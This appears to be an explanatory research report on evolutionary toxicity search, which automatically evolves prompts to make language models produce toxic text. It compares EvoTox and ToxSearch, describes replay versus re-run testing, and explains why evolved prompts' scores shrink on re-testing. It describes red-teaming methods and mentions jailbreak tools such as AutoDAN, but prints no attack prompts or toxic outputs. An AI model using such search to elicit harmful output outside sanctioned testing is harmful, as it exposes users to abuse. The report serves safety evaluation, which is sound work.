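# Does toxicity found by evolutionary search carry over to new models, new prompts and real users?

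## What evolutionary toxicity search is, and three ways its findings might generalise

Evolutionary toxicity search is an automatic method of testing large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers took the idea from software engineering, where programs search for inputs that make software fail. Here, the program sends a prompt to a model, scores the response for toxicity, rewrites the prompt and tries again, keeping the versions that produce the most toxic responses. After fifty to a few thousand trials, it has a collection of prompts that led that model to produce toxic text. It is much less clear what the collection reveals about other models, prompts the program never tried, or the responses ordinary users will get.

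In this work, "toxic" language is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The definition comes from Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the public page of a text-scoring service that Google's Jigsaw unit runs. It concerns manner more than danger, so a polite answer that helps a burglar could do real harm and still count as non-toxic.

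### Why developers test for toxic output, and why lists were not enough

Models learn from large amounts of human writing, some of it abusive or prejudiced. Developers filter that writing and then train the model further to avoid offensive replies, a step called alignment. Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025), in *How Toxic Can You Get?*, argue that alignment reduces toxicity but does not eliminate it, so aligned models still need testing before release.

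Such testing is routine. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had used Perspective to help evaluate their models' output. Academic researchers have used it too. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool, and 61 of them used it to evaluate language models.

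The simplest test is a fixed list of prompts. HarmfulQA, a widely used one, has about 1,900 questions that might provoke a harmful answer. A list is easy to run again, and every model gets the same questions. But a list can become too easy. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, that its recent models handled its standard set of disallowed requests almost perfectly. The set no longer gave a useful signal of progress, so OpenAI built a harder one.

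A list also doesn't change in response to the model's replies. If question 212 draws a slightly rude reply, a tester with a list moves on to question 213, while a search program tries variations on question 212. Human testers can do the same, but slowly. Automated methods can produce jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's refusals, quickly, but Corbo and colleagues object that many of them contain strange prefixes or scrambled passages that no ordinary user would type. They wanted a search that produces natural-sounding prompts. The searches still take their starting prompts from lists.

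### The basic loop

A search needs three components. The first is the model under test, called the source model here. The second is a prompt generator, a language model that rewrites prompts and can be a second copy of the source model. The third is a toxicity classifier, which automatically rates each response from 0 to 1.

In an invented, harmless example, the search starts from a seed prompt, meaning one taken from an existing list. The prompt generator then produces three rewrites in each generation.

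| Generation | Prompt sent to the source model | Score of the response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Review the soup at the village fair | 0.04 | First parent |
| 1 | Review the soup as a food critic | 0.07 | Dropped |
| 1 | Review the soup in verse | 0.03 | Dropped |
| 1 | Review the soup as a critic having a bad day | 0.15 | New parent |
| 2 | The same critic, in two sentences | 0.12 | Dropped |
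| 2 | The same critic, who has never liked soup | 0.24 | New parent |
| 2 | The same critic, for a local newspaper | 0.10 | Dropped |

The third generation would start from the prompt about the critic who has never liked soup. If no rewrite in the second generation had reached 0.15, the old parent would have stayed and the prompt generator would have tried again. The search stops after a set number of trials, and its evolved prompts are the ones it produced and kept for their high scores. EvoTox, the program by Corbo and colleagues, uses this one-parent method, while the program described in *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) keeps a population of prompts and can also merge two of them.

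Both programs use Perspective as the classifier. It scores a short text, here the model's response, from 0 to 1 for toxicity and for related attributes such as insult and threat. A score reflects how confident the classifier is that the text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. In the basic loop, the program that selects the prompts receives only these scores. It has no human judgments of the response, no access to the model's inner workings, and no information about whether anyone would write such a prompt.

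The choice of classifier therefore determines what the search selects for. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, ran a closely related search with OpenAI's moderation tool instead of Perspective and selected for its "illicit" score. Their results concern requests for wrongdoing and are not comparable with toxicity scores. Many more searches will have to change classifier soon, because Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026.

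### One prompt, many responses

The table gives each prompt a single score, but the same prompt may produce a refusal on one run and an insult on another. A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. One early draw can change the rest of the response. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a very low temperature the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely ones more often.

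Written out, a model and a prompt *p* define a probability distribution over responses *y*, and the classifier gives each response a score *c*(*y*). The typical toxicity of the prompt is the average over that distribution:

*T*(*p*) = average of *c*(*y*), for responses *y* drawn from the model given *p*

A search that samples one response per prompt observes *c*(*y*) for that response, not *T*(*p*), and uses this search score to decide whether to keep or drop the prompt. If someone sent the last winning soup prompt five more times, the responses might score 0.06, 0.21, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.11, but the recorded search score would still be 0.24.

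Shelar and Desell say that ToxSearch evaluates each prompt once, without resampling. In their 2026 paper, they note that a prompt may produce different responses depending on the model and its sampling settings, and they list repeated sampling as future work.

The settings also differ between studies, and sometimes within a single study. ToxSearch sampled responses at a temperature of 0.7. Corbo and colleagues requested 1.0 for every model, but DeepSeekV3's provider multiplies the requested value by 0.3, according to its documentation, so that model effectively ran at 0.3. A difference in score between two models can come partly from settings like these.

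The prompt generator also samples its text, so two searches from the same seed will end with different prompts. Researchers therefore repeat the whole search, 100 times for each pairing of model and prompt generator in the EvoTox experiments and ten times in the ToxSearch experiments.

### Three questions about generalisation

A search may end with evolved prompts that score highly on the source model. Whether that finding generalises is three separate questions, and evidence on one settles little about the other two.

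**Do the findings hold on other models?** Shelar and Desell took 437 prompts that ToxSearch had evolved on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and sent each one once to six other models. The mean toxicity score was 0.342 on the source model and between 0.158 and 0.240 on the others, a drop of roughly 30 to 54 per cent, so the toxicity carried over only in part. The comparison somewhat favours the source model, because the prompts were chosen for their high scores on it.

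**Do they hold for prompts outside the search?** A search is more useful if it shows that a certain kind of request makes the model rude, rather than just one exact sentence. Similar requests should then have the same effect, but the ToxSearch experiments suggest that this can't be assumed. The program had twelve ways of making new prompts out of old ones, such as swapping in a synonym, paraphrasing, or translating into Hindi and back. On average all twelve lowered the score, eleven of them by 0.06 to 0.08 and the twelfth, which Shelar and Desell measured against the best of ten earlier prompts, by 0.18. So a close variant of a high-scoring prompt tended to score lower, even on the same model. Shelar (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, also observes that existing searches often collapse onto a small family of successful prompts, and many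 variants of one idea are weak evidence about other topics.

**Do they hold in real use?** Error rates on deliberately difficult prompts can differ widely from those in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of difficult conversations, modelled on real ones, that the company assembled around cases its existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates on this set are "not representative of average production traffic". The warning applies at least as strongly to evolved prompts, since a search keeps a prompt only because the model did badly on it.

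The test conditions differ from real use in other ways. EvoTox opens a fresh chat for every prompt, with a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, and ToxSearch gives the source model no such instruction. Users have long conversations, often inside products whose makers have added instructions and filters. Filters should make toxic text rarer than in these tests, but a long, quarrelsome conversation could make it more common, and single-prompt searches cannot detect that effect.

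Any combination of answers is possible. The soup prompt might draw rude replies from every chatbot on the market even though no user will ever type it. A very common request might draw a toxic reply from only one model. An odd wording might work on ten models even though no paraphrase of it works on any of them.

### Replay and re-run

There are two ways to test whether the findings carry over to other models. In a replay, testers send the evolved prompts unchanged to a target model, one that played no part in the search. In a re-run, they start a new search on the target model, usually from the same seeds and with the same budget. The ToxSearch experiment with 437 prompts was a replay. Corbo and colleagues used re-runs, with new searches on each of four models ranging from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size).

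A model can pass a replay of the old prompts and still fail a re-run of the search. As Corbo and colleagues note, the score that guides the search depends on the model under test, so a new search will follow that model's own weaknesses. Suppose a second chatbot answers every evolved soup prompt politely and never scores above 0.05. A new search from the same seed might find within two generations that this chatbot gives toxic replies when it writes limericks, and reach 0.30. The reverse can happen when a short or unlucky new search misses a weakness that the old prompts expose.

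A low score on replay therefore supports only the narrow claim that these wordings do not work on this model. The claim is even narrower if the developer has trained the model on the same prompts or similar ones.

OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra reflects this distinction, although it uses jailbreaks rather than toxicity prompts. OpenAI replays jailbreaks from earlier testing periods as regression tests, to check that old faults have not come back, and also runs new rounds of automated attacks against the new model. It took half the prompts in its fixed set of attacks from an attacking program that had supplied no training data, so that a good result could not be due only to the model's familiarity with the attacks.

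Replay is appealing largely because it takes less computing time than a new search. Sending 437 prompts once to a new model requires it to generate 437 responses. In the 2026 experiments of Shelar and Desell, a single search of 2,000 evaluations typically took 18 to 22 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and they ran ten searches for each configuration.

### What depends on the answer

The most practical question is whether a result survives a model update, because developers revise their models often. If evolved prompts keep their effect from one version to the next, a library of them stays useful, and rerunning it will quickly show whether an update has made the model more or less toxic. If they lose their effect for reasons unconnected with safety, such as a small shift in how the model reacts to one phrase, scores on the old library will fall even though the underlying weakness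 remains, and only a new search could distinguish this from real progress.

Using prompts evolved on one model to compare it with another also biases the comparison against the first model, because the search selected prompts that made it fail. OpenAI acknowledges a similar bias in its own results. Two earlier models, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused fewer of the fixed attacks than Astra did, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. Part of Astra's lead in that test therefore comes from how OpenAI built it.

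Then there is the risk to users. If *q*(*p*) is the share of all users' prompts that are exactly *p*, the average toxicity that users meet is

*R* = sum over all prompts of *q*(*p*) × *T*(*p*)

A search looks for the largest *T*(*p*) it can find and ignores *q*(*p*). Shelar and Desell describe their aim as characterising the worst case over allowed prompts. This aim is reasonable, since one appalling reply to one teenager matters even if it is rare. But the worst case is a different quantity from *R*. A prompt with a search score of 0.6 adds almost nothing to *R* if hardly anyone sends it or anything like it.

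Corbo and colleagues argue that their evolved prompts represent real interactions better than jailbreaks do, because the evolved prompts read like natural language. This comparison seems fair, but natural wording shows only that a person could have written the prompt. Estimating *q*(*p*) requires records of what people write.

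## The search methods and their results on the model they searched

EvoTox and ToxSearch both use the basic loop but organise the search differently. EvoTox, which Corbo and colleagues developed at the Politecnico di Milano and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, runs short searches with a single parent. ToxSearch, which Shelar and Desell developed at the Rochester Institute of Technology, runs longer searches with a population. The experiments also differ, mainly in the number of models searched and the number of repeats.

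| | EvoTox | ToxSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One seed prompt | The same 100 seed prompts in every search |
| Prompts kept | One parent | A growing population |
| Rewriting | Five rewrites per generation, one for each category | Twelve operators, applied to two or three parents |
| Score | Highest of six Perspective attributes | Perspective's toxicity attribute |
| Length of a search | 10 generations, 50 tests | 50 generations, about 1,000 prompts |
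| Source models | Four, from 7 to 671 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Prompt generators | The source model itself and two versions of Vicuna | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Repeats | 100 for each setting | 10 |
| Baselines | Five | None |

### How EvoTox searches

EvoTox adapts an evolution strategy, a method engineers first used to optimise numbers. The classic version adds a little random noise to the current best solution and keeps the result if it is at least as good. Random noise would turn a sentence into gibberish, so EvoTox has a language model rephrase the prompt instead. Many evolutionary programs also merge two solutions, a step called crossover, but Corbo and colleagues left it out because they saw no natural way to apply it to meaningful prompts.

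One search runs as follows:

1. The program draws a seed prompt from HarmfulQA, and this becomes the first parent.
2. It asks the prompt generator for five rewrites of the parent. Each request names one category of toxic content that the rewrite should make more likely: homophobic, insulting, racist, sexist or generally toxic.
3. It sends each rewrite to the source model in a fresh chat and collects one response.
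4. Perspective scores the five responses.
5. If the best rewrite scores at least as high as the parent, it becomes the new parent. Otherwise the parent stays.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for ten generations, which makes 50 tests.

The team chose ten generations because the average score had levelled off by then in preliminary trials, with further gains below 0.01. Testers can replace the five categories with their own.

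Perspective returns several scores for each response, and the program needs a single number to compare prompts. EvoTox takes the highest of six attributes: severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content. For a response *y* to the prompt *p*, the search score is

*F*(*p*) = max { *s*₁(*y*), *s*₂(*y*), …, *s*₆(*y*) }

A reply that scores 0.38 for insult and below 0.10 on the other five therefore counts as 0.38. This rule can lead one search toward insults and another toward profanity, depending on which the source model produces more readily. It also makes the score somewhat broader than the usual definition of toxicity, since a reply can be sexually explicit without being rude. ToxSearch uses a different attribute, so a score of 0.5 has different meanings in the two studies.

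Corbo and colleagues tried three additions to this plain version. The informed version includes the parent's score in each rewrite request, so that the prompt generator can infer which changes are working. The stateful version also includes a history of the previous five steps. The third addition, which they call "gaslighting", halves any score above 0.35 during selection, so a response that scored 0.40 counts as 0.20 and ranks below one that scored 0.30. This is meant to move the search away from a prompt that is good but no longer improving, towards other kinds of prompt that might do better.

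They chose 0.35 because it was the average score at which their preliminary searches levelled off. A typical search therefore ended with only moderate classifier confidence that the text was toxic.

### The comparison with existing tests

The main experiment searched four aligned models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 13B and DeepSeekV3, which has 671 billion parameters. The prompts for each model came from three generators: the model itself, Vicuna, and a version of Vicuna without alignment training, usually called uncensored. When Vicuna is the model being searched, the first two generators are the same, so there are eleven pairings. The team ran four versions of EvoTox on every pairing (plain, informed, informed with the discount, and all three additions together) and repeated each search 100 times, for a total of 4,400 searches and 220,000 tests.

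The team could repeat the searches this many times because each one is short. The source model took about ten seconds to write a typical response, and Perspective took about a tenth of a second to score it. On the three models the team ran on its own machines, EvoTox took 22 to 35 per cent longer on average than the baselines for the same number of tests. A single search would therefore take roughly ten minutes.

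The five baselines were:

- random search, which draws questions from HarmfulQA without rewriting them
- AdvBench, a dataset of about 1,000 harmful requests
- MaliciousInstruct, a dataset of 100 instructions covering ten kinds of malicious intent
- a set of 80 existing jailbreak templates
- AutoDAN, an evolutionary program that breeds jailbreaks using token probabilities from inside the model.

AutoDAN could not run on DeepSeekV3, which the team reached only through its public interface. Every method had the same number of tests in each session, and its result was the highest score it found. This gave each method an equal number of chances to draw an unusually toxic reply, which is fairer than comparing the best of 50 responses with a single one.

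All four versions of EvoTox beat all the baselines on every pairing. The p-values were below 0.0001 and the effect sizes above 0.9.

### Reading the effect size

The p-value here comes from the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of two sets of results and does not assume a bell-shaped distribution. A very small p-value means that a difference this large would be unlikely if the two methods performed alike, but it does not measure how much better one method is. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out in its advice on randomised experiments that any difference becomes significant with enough repetitions, and that a separate effect size is needed to judge whether the difference matters.

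Corbo and colleagues use the Vargha–Delaney measure, written *Â*. It estimates the probability that a randomly chosen run of method A gives a higher score than a randomly chosen run of method B, with ties counting half:

*Â* = (pairs in which A is higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

A value of 0.5 means that neither method has an advantage, and 1 means that A scored higher in every pair. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (2019) shows that the value can be calculated by counting. Suppose three runs of A score 0.30, 0.42 and 0.55, and three runs of B score 0.12, 0.25 and 0.45. The first two runs of A each beat two runs of B, and the third beats all three. A therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, and *Â* is 7/9, or about 0.78.

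The usual labels for these values are conventions. Corbo and colleagues class values of 0.71 and above as large. *Agile Effort Estimation* (2022), a replication study in software engineering, starts "large" at 0.8 and warns that its thresholds are not definitive, so 0.78 would be a medium effect there. A result above 0.9 is large under either scheme. With 100 runs on each side, EvoTox won more than 9,000 of the 10,000 pairs in each comparison.

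The finding would also remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Testing many pairs of methods raises the odds that one will look significant by luck. Comparing four versions with the available baselines on eleven pairings makes 208 comparisons. The strictest common correction would divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by that number, giving 0.00024, and the reported p-values are still below that.

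*Â* does not measure how far apart two methods' scores are. If every run of A ended at 0.31 and every run of B at 0.30, *Â* would be 1, although nobody reading the responses would notice a difference. For EvoTox, there is more direct evidence of a noticeable difference, because human experts who read a sample of responses rated those to evolved prompts as much more toxic than those to the seeds.

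### What the margin over the baselines means

Most of the baselines (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, the jailbreak templates and AutoDAN) are meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request, and Perspective gives a compliant answer a low score if it is polite. EvoTox, by contrast, optimises the Perspective score, which is also the score used to compare the methods.

Corbo and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock apologies and found that AutoDAN had the lowest refusal rate of all the methods. Its responses were still much less toxic than EvoTox's. The result therefore supports the claim that EvoTox is better at making models rude, but it is weaker evidence about getting past refusals.

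Random search is the baseline closest in purpose to EvoTox, since it uses the same list of questions and no jailbreaks. But it doesn't use rewrites meant to provoke, for example, an insulting reply, and it doesn't build on its best result. The large gap between the two methods could come mainly from the rewriting instruction, with selection over the generations adding little. A useful extra baseline would be to generate 50 separate rewrites of the same seed with the same prompt generator, in the same five categories, and report the best score without any evolution.

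The rise in average score over the generations does not show that selection works, because the plain program never replaces its parent with a lower-scoring prompt, so its best score can only stay level or rise. Keeping the best score from fifty unconnected attempts would also produce a rising curve. Which part of EvoTox finds the toxic responses matters little to a tester who only wants to find them. It matters more for generalisation, because a broad instruction to provoke insults might work on many models, while a wording that survived ten rounds of selection may suit only the model used in the search.

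### Versions, peaks and prompt generators

The plain, informed and discounted versions had similar typical scores. Corbo and colleagues compared them with one another on all eleven pairings, and only one of the 33 comparisons gave a p-value below 0.05. One or two would be expected by chance. The version with all three additions to the plain one was clearly worse on ten pairings, with effect sizes between 0.67 and 0.92 in favour of the simpler versions. On the eleventh, DeepSeekV3 testing itself, all four versions performed alike. The team suggests that too much context may overwhelm a model's attention, but did not test this.

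The versions of EvoTox compare differently on their highest scores than on their typical scores. The plain version reached the highest single score in 9 per cent of cases, the informed one in 36 per cent and the discounted one in 54 per cent, which correspond to one, four and six of the eleven pairings. The discount looks promising on this measure, but each highest score comes from a single response, the best from 100 searches, so repeating the whole experiment could easily change the order.

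The existing jailbreak templates scored much lower than EvoTox on average, but on some pairings their highest toxicity scores were above EvoTox's. In those cases, a tester who used only EvoTox to look for a model's worst behaviour would have missed the most toxic response. Running the templates as well takes little extra effort.

The choice of prompt generator had a clearer effect. Searches with the uncensored Vicuna reached significantly higher scores than self-tests, with an effect size above 0.64, which Corbo and colleagues class as medium. Scores also rose faster with Vicuna. DeepSeekV3 was no better as a prompt generator than much smaller models. Vicuna plausibly did better because aligned generators sometimes refuse to write provocative prompts or tone them down.

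A search score depends partly on the language model that generates the prompts. If two chatbots each generate their own test prompts and the first gets a lower score, it may be more polite or just worse at writing provocative prompts. Using the same generator for both removes that ambiguity, but a different generator might still draw worse responses from either chatbot.

### How ToxSearch searches

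ToxSearch begins with 100 seed prompts instead of one. Shelar and Desell merged HarmfulQA with a related list, removed duplicates and drew 100 questions at random from the remaining 2,481. They used the same 100 in every search. The program sends each seed to the source model once, scores the response for toxicity and then breeds new prompts from the pool.

Early versions kept the population at a fixed size. They quickly settled on one topic and failed to find toxic responses. In the published version the population grows, and the program sorts it into tiers that depend on the best score so far, *S*:

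elite if the score is at least 0.70 × *S*

removed if the score is at most 0.03 × *S*

Everything in between is non-elite. If the best score is 0.40, a prompt needs 0.28 to be elite. Once another prompt reaches 0.60, the bar rises to 0.42 and a prompt with a score of 0.30 is no longer elite. The proportional bar is meant to leave room for several topics. If the program instead kept the top ten prompts, ten near-copies of one successful prompt could fill every place.

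In each generation the program picks two or three parents at random from the tiers. Which tiers it draws on depends on recent progress:

| Mode | Condition | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Neither condition below applies | One elite, one non-elite |
| Explore | No new best score over the last five generations | One elite, two non-elites |
| Exploit | The average score over the last five generations is falling | Two elites, one non-elite |

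The program fits a straight line to the last five averages and treats the average as falling if the line's slope is below −0.001. If the search has also stalled, the falling average takes priority. The reasoning is that a stalled search needs more variety, while one that is getting worse should go back to what worked.

The program then applies its twelve operators to the parents. Ten operators rewrite a single prompt, for instance by replacing a word with its opposite, changing the style or adding spelling mistakes. One of these ten, taken from EvoTox, shows the prompt generator the ten highest-scoring prompts with their scores and asks for another. The other two are crossovers, which combine a pair of parents. According to the published pseudocode, two parents produce 22 attempts per generation and three produce 36. A sizeable share of the attempts fail because the prompt generator refuses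 or returns something that is not a question.

The paper's text defines the elite by the threshold above, but the pseudocode takes the top 30 per cent of the population by rank. When most prompts score close to zero, the threshold may admit only a handful, while the ranking still admits 30 per cent. The text also describes removing non-elite prompts throughout the runs, although all three modes draw on them. Anyone who wants to reproduce the search exactly would have to check the code.

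### What ToxSearch found on Llama 3.1 8B

Shelar and Desell ran the search ten times, with Llama 3.1 8B as both prompt generator and source model. To save memory, they used heavily compressed copies that store each parameter in roughly three bits. Compression can change how a model responds, so the scores strictly apply only to those copies.

The 437 elite prompts from the ten searches had search scores from 0.279 to 0.603, and half scored at or below 0.333. As in EvoTox, the typical score was moderate, and even the highest was far below 1.

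The spread suggests how much the searches can differ. If the team applied the threshold rule at the end of each search, an elite prompt that scored 0.279 must come from a search whose best score was at most 0.40 (0.279 / 0.70 = 0.399). Another search reached 0.603. All ten searches used the same 100 seeds, so sampling alone could have produced this gap. The effect of using a different set of seeds is unknown.

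Later runs of the same program also varied. In January 2026 Shelar and Desell compared plain ToxSearch with a newer version. The plain version's peak over five searches was about 0.47, well below the earlier 0.603. The settings were similar but may not have matched exactly. With so few searches, a single high score reached by chance can determine the peak.

ToxSearch originally had no baseline, so its scores could not show whether the population, tiers and modes justified the added complexity. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) partly addresses this by comparing ToxSearch and its newer version with RainbowPlus, another team's program. RainbowPlus fills a grid of risk categories and attack styles with the best prompt it can find for each cell. All three programs used the same seeds and had about 1,000 evaluations per search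 on Llama 3.1 8B.

RainbowPlus kept a higher best score over the course of its searches, but the three programs' final peak scores did not differ significantly. The newer version of ToxSearch did not repeat the advantage it had shown in January. Shelar and Desell ran each program only seven times and caution that a lack of significant differences does not prove the programs equal. The results suggest that the three elaborate searches reach roughly similar peaks, but Shelar and Desell did not test a simpler method, such as random rewriting, to see how high it would score.

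The searches were repeated only a few times because they can take a long time to run. One search with 1,000 evaluations took nearly 13 hours when the newer version ran without parallel workers, while an EvoTox search of 50 tests took about ten minutes.

### What a successful re-run establishes

EvoTox beat the baselines on four models from four developers, the largest nearly a hundred times the size of the smallest, which is good evidence that the method works on more than one model. Corbo and colleagues did not tune the settings separately for each model, so the success on DeepSeekV3 did not depend on tuning for that model. They also used only the text DeepSeekV3 returned, much as an outside tester would have to do with a commercial chatbot.

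The four models in the test date from October 2023 to March 2025, and none is a closed commercial model. ToxSearch adds little evidence about other models because all its searches ran on one model, and Shelar and Desell list the single model and single classifier among the limits of their later comparison. It is not known whether either program would beat the same baselines on a leading model of late 2026, but a tester with access to one could find out by running a new search.

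The EvoTox experiment did not test whether the prompts themselves carry over to other models. Each of the 4,400 searches ended with a best prompt for its own source model, and the team never sent these prompts to another model. ToxSearch did, with the partial carry-over already described. EvoTox's published scores would be the same whether the prompts that made Mistral rude and those that made DeepSeekV3 rude all worked on the other model or all failed on it.

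## Why scores fall on re-testing even when the model stays the same

An evolved prompt will usually score lower when a tester sends it to the same model again, even with the same settings and classifier. The search kept the prompt because one response to it scored high, and some of that score was probably luck. The second response is a new draw, so that luck doesn't carry over.

The same overstatement occurs whenever people pick a winner from noisy measurements and then report the measurement that made it win. For example, companies run A/B tests in which they show different versions of a web page to different visitors and launch the one that did best. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) calls the overstatement the winner's curse. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse, after a paper of that name by Smith and Winkler (2006), which showed that anyone who picks the highest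 estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. This report calls it selection bias when it affects evolved prompts. A perfect toxicity classifier would not remove it, because it comes from the picking.

### The shrinkage formula

The search score *S* of a prompt has two parts:

*S* = *T* + *E*

*T* is the prompt's true average, written *T*(*p*) earlier, and *E* is noise, the amount by which the one sampled response scored above or below that average.

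Suppose the true averages of all the prompts a search tries follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Suppose the noise follows another normal distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and is unrelated to *T*. The standard deviation measures spread, and its square is the variance. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The variances of unrelated quantities add up, so the variance of the search scores is τ² + σ².
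2. The covariance of *S* and *T*, which measures how far they move together, is τ², because the noise in *S* is unrelated to *T*.
3. With normal distributions, the best prediction of *T* from *S* is a straight line through the two means. Its slope is the covariance divided by the variance of *S*.

That slope is the shrinkage factor:

*k* = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

A prompt with search score *s* then has this expected true average:

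μ + *k* × (*s* − μ)

The noise in a new test averages zero, so this is also the prompt's expected score on re-testing. A prompt is expected to keep only the fraction *k* of its apparent advantage over the average prompt.

Animal breeders have used the same relation for decades. When a farmer breeds from the cows with the highest milk yields, the daughters' yields fall back towards the herd average, because part of the mothers' advantage came from good feed or a good year. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the breeders' equation to programs in which a language model rewrites an instruction and keeps the new version if it scores better, which is close to what EvoTox does.

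### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. The true averages have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.08. The shrinkage factor is

*k* = 0.0016 ÷ (0.0016 + 0.0064) = 0.2

A prompt with a search score of 0.34 is 0.14 above the mean of 0.20. On re-testing, that gap is expected to shrink to a fifth of its size, which gives an expected score of 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.228, a fall of 33 per cent on the same model. The true averages of such prompts vary around 0.228 with a standard deviation of about 0.036, so fewer than one in a thousand have a true average as high as 0.34.

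Averaging several responses per prompt during the search weakens the effect, because with *n* responses the variance of the noise drops to σ²/*n*.

| Responses averaged per prompt | Shrinkage factor | Expected fresh score after a search score of 0.34 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.228 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.270 | 21% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.300 | 12% |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.332 | 2% |

How far scores fall depends on the ratio of σ to τ. A search that scores each prompt once can't be used to estimate this ratio, because it records only the combined spread. A tester can estimate *k* by taking a random sample of the prompts the search tried, including the ones it dropped, collecting two new responses to each, and calculating the correlation between the first and second scores.

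Real scores do not follow the formula exactly, because they cannot go below zero and the noise is very skewed for a prompt that usually draws a refusal but occasionally draws an insult. When Hu and Tang compared predicted shrinkage factors with observed ones, the normal model was off by 0.064 on average. Using the actual distribution of effects cut the error to 0.034.

The formula also affects how to read ToxSearch's finding that all twelve operators lowered scores on average. Shelar and Desell compared each new prompt with parents that the program had often picked for high scores, which were partly luck. Some of the drop would have appeared even if the program had re-sent the parents unchanged. The bias is probably largest for the operator they compared with the best of ten earlier prompts. Re-sending the parents would show how much of each drop the rewriting caused.

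### The best of many draws

The reported result of a search is its best score, and the best of a set of noisy scores tends to be higher when the set is larger. If 50 prompts all have a true average of exactly 0.20 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, the highest of the 50 scores will be about 0.38 on average, even though the winning prompt's true average is still 0.20.

| Number of draws | Expected maximum, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
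|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.46 |

An EvoTox search runs 50 tests, and a ToxSearch search runs about 1,000. Their real scores may not behave like these invented ones, but a longer search tends to produce a higher peak score even if the prompts it finds are no worse.

Usually the prompts do differ, and then a search can both overestimate the winning prompt's toxicity and miss the most toxic prompt. With the spread of 0.04 from the worked example, the best of 50 search scores is about 0.40 on average, but the winning prompt has a true average of only 0.24. The most toxic of the 50 prompts has a true average of about 0.29, and the search has probably dropped it after a response that happened to score low.

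Berman and colleagues give these gaps separate names. The winner's score overstates the winner's own average by 0.16 (the "selective" winner's curse) and the highest average among the options by 0.11 (the "global" winner's curse). The difference of 0.05 is the regret, the loss from picking the wrong option. Testers need the selective figure to predict what will happen on re-testing, and can use the global figure to estimate how toxic the worst prompt in the pool is.

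The overstatement shrinks when the options are far apart, because the winner's lead then comes mostly from a real difference rather than luck. Smith and Winkler (2007) published figures for three options, correcting an error in their original simulation. When all three are equal, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. The error falls to 0.54 when the separation is one standard deviation and to 0.07 when it is three. Selection bias is therefore small when a search finds one prompt far more toxic than all the others. The searches described so far mostly ended with many moderate scores close together, where the bias is larger.

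### How large the effect is in real systems

Hu and Tang measured this effect directly. They had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving arithmetic problems. In each generation, the program tried four rewrites on a small set of test items and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 items never used for selection.

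With 16 test items, the final instruction's recorded accuracy was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than on the unused items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a separate analysis of single generations with 16 items, the best rewrite kept between 1 and 51 per cent of its measured advantage over the average rewrite. The invented factor of 0.2 is within that range.

Some of the reported gains were not real. When a newer Qwen model started from an instruction that was already good, the average reported gains in the 16-item runs were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks. Performance actually fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second.

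Noise in these experiments comes mainly from which items are in the test set, whereas in a toxicity search it comes from random variation in the model's responses. So the effect sizes do not carry over to toxicity searches, although the mechanism does.

The closest evidence on how much the responses themselves vary comes from tests of refusals. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models, with five runs at each of four temperatures, and had another language model label each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. On Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.7, the model and temperature that ToxSearch used, 17 per cent of the requests did not get the same label in all five runs, compared with 24 per cent at a temperature of 1.0. Some of these differences arose because the labelling model was inconsistent, and Larsen measured compliance,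 not toxicity.

A single response still matched the verdict from all the runs 92.5 per cent of the time, but most of those requests were ones the model nearly always refused. Models responded less consistently to requests they complied with more often. If toxicity follows the same pattern, scores for the prompts a search keeps will vary more from run to run than scores for an average prompt.

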